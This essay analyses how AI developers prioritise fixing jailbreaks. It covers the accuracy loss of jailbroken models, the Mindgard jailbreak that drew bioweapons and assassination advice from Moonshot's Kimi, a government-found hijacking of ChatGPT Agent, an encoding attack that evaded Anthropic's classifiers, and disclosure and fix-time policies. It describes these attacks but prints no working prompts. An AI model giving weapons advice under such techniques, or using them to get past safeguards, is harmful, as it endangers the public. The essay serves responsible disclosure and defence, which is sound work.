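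$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

Across eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, but the repeated-rewriting attack had a tax of 91%, leaving about eight correct answers in 100. Many-shot jailbreaking largely preserved accuracy but succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. To trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to seem to be about things like bombs. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

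"The Jailbreak Tax: How Useful Are Your Jailbreak Outputs?" found no clear relationship between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax, the share of the model's accuracy lost when the jailbreak is used. Suppose one jailbreak gets answers to 95% of requests with a tax of 90%, while another gets answers to only 20% with no tax. The first would give people far more answers to screenshot, but if the model is normally right 90% of the time, it would produce only about 9 correct answers per 100 requests, compared with 18 for the second.

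These results make it reasonable to doubt a viral jailbreak claim until somebody has checked the model's answers. They don't establish that attention depends more on novelty than on harm, because neither study measured attention or included unpublicised jailbreaks, which might produce equally poor answers.

The results also come from older models. The 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses in the strongest Claude models, partly because those models could decode disguised requests that weaker models could not. Nikolić and colleagues had found that losses were no smaller in large Llama models than in small ones. The methods differ enough to explain some of the conflict. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which another AI rewrote the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the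 best result, as a determined attacker would.

Jailbroken models still lose some capability on harder work. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals fell by an average of 40% on an agentic task. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model is too impaired to be dangerous.

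### Moonshot's reply

In July 2026 Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The dates below come from bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which summarises a BBC report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
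|---|---|
| 27 July | Mindgard emailed Moonshot about the jailbreak |
| A week later | Mindgard wrote again |
| 12 September | Mindgard published a blog post |
| September | The BBC asked Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacted Mindgard |

Mindgard says Moonshot had not replied when the blog post appeared, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard left essential details of the technique out of its public account, according to *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez*, a Romanian report from Știrile ProTV. The coverage therefore put pressure on Moonshot without giving readers a working jailbreak. If Moonshot replied because of the BBC, it probably did so to protect its reputation.

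The case is good evidence that press attention can get an answer when private emails don't, but not that it got the jailbreak fixed. Moonshot said it was reviewing the matter and talking to Mindgard, and that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. A model with a high refusal rate can still have a serious jailbreak, since it can refuse nearly every plain request but answer when someone uses the right technique. Kimi is also an open-weight model, so a fix might not reach every copy.

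The headlines about Kimi fit the idea that shock attracts attention. They led with bioweapons and assassinations, although Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers had not established whether the advice would work. Mindgard's warning that hackers might use a jailbroken K2.6 to launch cyberattacks was less prominent. Still, biological weapons would be the worse outcome if the advice did work, so editors had a reason besides shock to lead with them.

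Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Anthropic's cyber reporting channel is more open than its biology channel because of outside pressure, not severity. Even if they are right, their example concerns the rules for reporting jailbreaks, and Anthropic could still fix a severe biology jailbreak first.

### Flaws that governments reported privately

Developers have also fixed serious flaws before the public knew about them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's testers at CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business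 day.

This is the clearest evidence that developers can act quickly without public attention. But the attack combined ordinary software flaws with an attempt to hijack the agent, and software flaws are often easier to repair than a model's tendency to answer a disguised request. The one-day fix is therefore a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI could fix a typical jailbreak.

From May 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met the company's staff about once a week. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The company responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifiers, but didn't say how long each fix took.

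Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no times either, but it describes one fix that took a lot of work. The government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to avoid detection, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do that much work on a jailbreak the public hadn't seen.

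NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, confirms that both companies made concrete improvements because of this research. But the companies chose which examples to publish and had no reason to choose reports they had handled slowly.

Government testers also have advantages that most researchers lack. Developers invited them in, gave them special access and assigned staff to work with them. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, has had a more mixed experience, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and don't guarantee action. To get attention for a finding, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact people on the relevant teams personally. Publicity may therefore matter most to people who lack such contacts, or the access to senior officials that Amazon had when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

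Companies can also find and fix flaws themselves. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection attacks. Public pressure did not force this fix, although the company may have wanted to avoid future embarrassment.

These private arrangements are voluntary, so a company can narrow them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left British testers out of pre-release testing for Claude Mythos 5.1. The testers can still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

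### Whether famous jailbreaks take time from quiet ones

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that work on famous jailbreaks delays work on little-known ones. An engineer can't retrain two classifiers at once, but one update can cover several jailbreaks, as Peng and colleagues showed, so time spent on a famous prompt may also protect against little-known ones that use the same trick.

Public attention can also lead a company to put more people on fixing jailbreaks. Suppose a team needs ten days to fix a quiet jailbreak, but first spends two days fixing a viral one. The quiet fix is then ready on day 12. If the company responds to the publicity by expanding the team so that it works 25% faster, both fixes take 9.6 days in total, and the quiet one is ready earlier than if nothing had gone viral. The team would have to work 20% faster to break even.

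New engineers probably wouldn't help much in the first week, since someone would have to train them. They are more likely to help later, as when Anthropic assigned staff to joint research with the government after the Fable 5 episode. Fixes for jailbreaks that get little publicity are delayed most when a series of viral ones keeps interrupting a team of fixed size. Developers don't publish their queues of pending fixes, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

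### Publishing to get a response

Publicity may be the only way a finder with no powerful contacts can pressure a company that ignores private reports. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI and Mindgard's emails to Moonshot both support this argument. In such cases, the threat to the company's reputation can correct the order of fixes by getting the company to add a jailbreak it had left out of its queue.

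There are sometimes ways other than publicity to get a jailbreak fixed. CERT/CC can contact the developer and set a publication date, and a large customer can threaten to leave. Someone who finds a jailbreak can also announce that it exists without publishing the technique, as Mindgard did. The invented figures below compare these choices.

| What the finder does | Harm per day | Days until fixed | Total harm |
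|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately to a slow developer | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Publishes the technique | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Publishes that it exists, without the technique | 2 | 15 | 30 |

Publishing the technique gets the fastest fix and does the most harm. But if the developer would never have acted on a private report, the harm from staying silent passes 100 units after 100 days, and even full publication becomes the better choice. Withholding the technique works best here, but only if the developer takes the claim seriously without public proof, which it may not do, particularly if the finder is unknown.

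A researcher who wants a jailbreak fixed can see how long the fix takes but usually can't see the harm done in the meantime. If public posts get answers in days and private emails get none, more researchers will post publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that frustrated finders may publish to gain attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement to tell an organisation about its faults, especially when it might not pay them.

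Fixing public jailbreaks first can create a cycle, even if the developer makes each decision correctly. A published jailbreak is more likely to be exploited, so it often should be fixed first. But each time a developer fixes one while private reports wait, finders learn that publishing gets a faster fix. More finders then publish, and private reports wait even longer. A developer can slow the cycle by answering private reports promptly, including those it decides not to fix soon.

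Researchers who compete for attention also have a reason to choose shocking demonstrations and exaggerate their results. Souly and colleagues thought exaggeration was perhaps more common than not among people who develop jailbreaks. This gives AI developers some justification for discounting what they read, which makes them less likely to take an accurate warning seriously.

### Dismissing a jailbreak as hype

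Somebody who knows about visibility bias can make the opposite mistake and assume that a famous jailbreak must be overrated. A trivial demonstration doesn't prove that the technique is harmless, because an attacker might get working malicious code with the same technique a hobbyist used to get a rude poem.

CAISI's testers nearly made this mistake with ChatGPT Agent. They first thought the flaws they found were useless to attackers, because OpenAI's other security measures seemed to block any attack. They later found they could get past those measures by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. If someone had posted the flaws online before then, people could easily have dismissed them as hype.

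Average scores can also be falsely reassuring. Most of the jailbreaks Souly and colleagues tested were weak, but an attacker who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best answer would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. A jailbreak that fails on most requests may still work on the one an attacker cares about.

Developers should test the claim on difficult tasks and check the answers. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* puts it, "confident nonsense carries no uplift". Uplift means helping someone reach an outcome they couldn't otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. If an expert finds that the answers are nonsense, or that a search engine gives the same help, the developer can fix the jailbreak later, however famous it is. If the answers are good, the developer shouldn't give the jailbreak lower priority because the person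 who posted them was looking for attention.

### Deadlines, published times and reserved effort

Engineers could cite deadlines based on severity when an executive wants a viral prompt fixed at once. A developer could promise preliminary protection within, say, two days for a critical jailbreak and 30 days for a mild one. Press coverage alone wouldn't change the deadline, but posting the technique could, because it makes the jailbreak easier to find. CISA similarly sets shorter deadlines for fixing software vulnerabilities when there is evidence of real attacks.

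A company that grades its own jailbreaks could avoid a short deadline by choosing a low grade. The independent appeals that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would make this harder, because senior managers would have to approve overruling the expert and the company would publish how often they did so. A deadline could also encourage a company to rush out a classifier that blocks many harmless requests. Separate deadlines for preliminary protection and a lasting fix would reduce that risk.

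None of this helps if nobody reads the report, so every report needs a deadline for a human reply. The deadline could be the same for all reports, because nobody yet knows how severe each one is. A deadline of five working days would have exposed Moonshot's silence by early August.

If AI developers published how long each fix took, researchers could measure visibility bias, the tendency to fix publicized jailbreaks first. Comparing public jailbreaks that made the news with public ones that didn't would tell them more than comparing public jailbreaks with private ones, because public ones are more dangerous and may be easier to fix.

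| Median days to fix | In the news | Public but not in the news | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| Low severity | 6 | 40 | 60 |

An attacker could look up any of the jailbreaks in the first two columns, so if news coverage cut the wait for a low-severity fix from 40 days to six, the company was probably protecting its reputation. The comparison isn't perfect, because news stories can attract users who would never have searched for a jailbreak. But a developer with these figures would still have to explain why it fixed mild jailbreaks in the news five times as fast as severe private ones.

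The figures would also have to include unfixed jailbreaks and how many days each has been open. Otherwise a company could improve its median by never finishing the hard ones. Someone independent should also retest the fixes, since blocking a specific string can close a report without stopping a reworded prompt. With those safeguards, publishing fix times seems the most promising of the three remedies, because it gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason to fix jailbreaks that get little publicity.

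Reserving some engineering time for unpublicised jailbreaks would directly protect work on fixing them. Suppose one engineer in a team of five works only on unpublicised jailbreaks, and a viral jailbreak needs eight days of one person's work. If the work divides evenly, the other four engineers fix the viral jailbreak in two days, 0.4 days longer than all five would have taken. An unpublicised jailbreak that needs ten days of one person's work is fixed in ten working days, regardless of what is in the news.

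Managers should be able to suspend the reserve when a severe jailbreak is public and urgently needs fixing, as long as they record why and restore the time afterwards. The reserved engineer may sometimes have nothing important to fix, so the job should include searching for new flaws. OpenAI already searches continuously for new prompt injection attacks on its Atlas agent, though it hasn't said that it protects staff time for this work from interruptions.

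Developers could add a cheaper safeguard by splitting the scoring between two existing employees. One would grade what a jailbreak lets an attacker do before learning whether it is in the news, and the other would then score its discoverability. A viral prompt would still score higher for being easy to find, but its fame would be less likely to influence the grade for harm.
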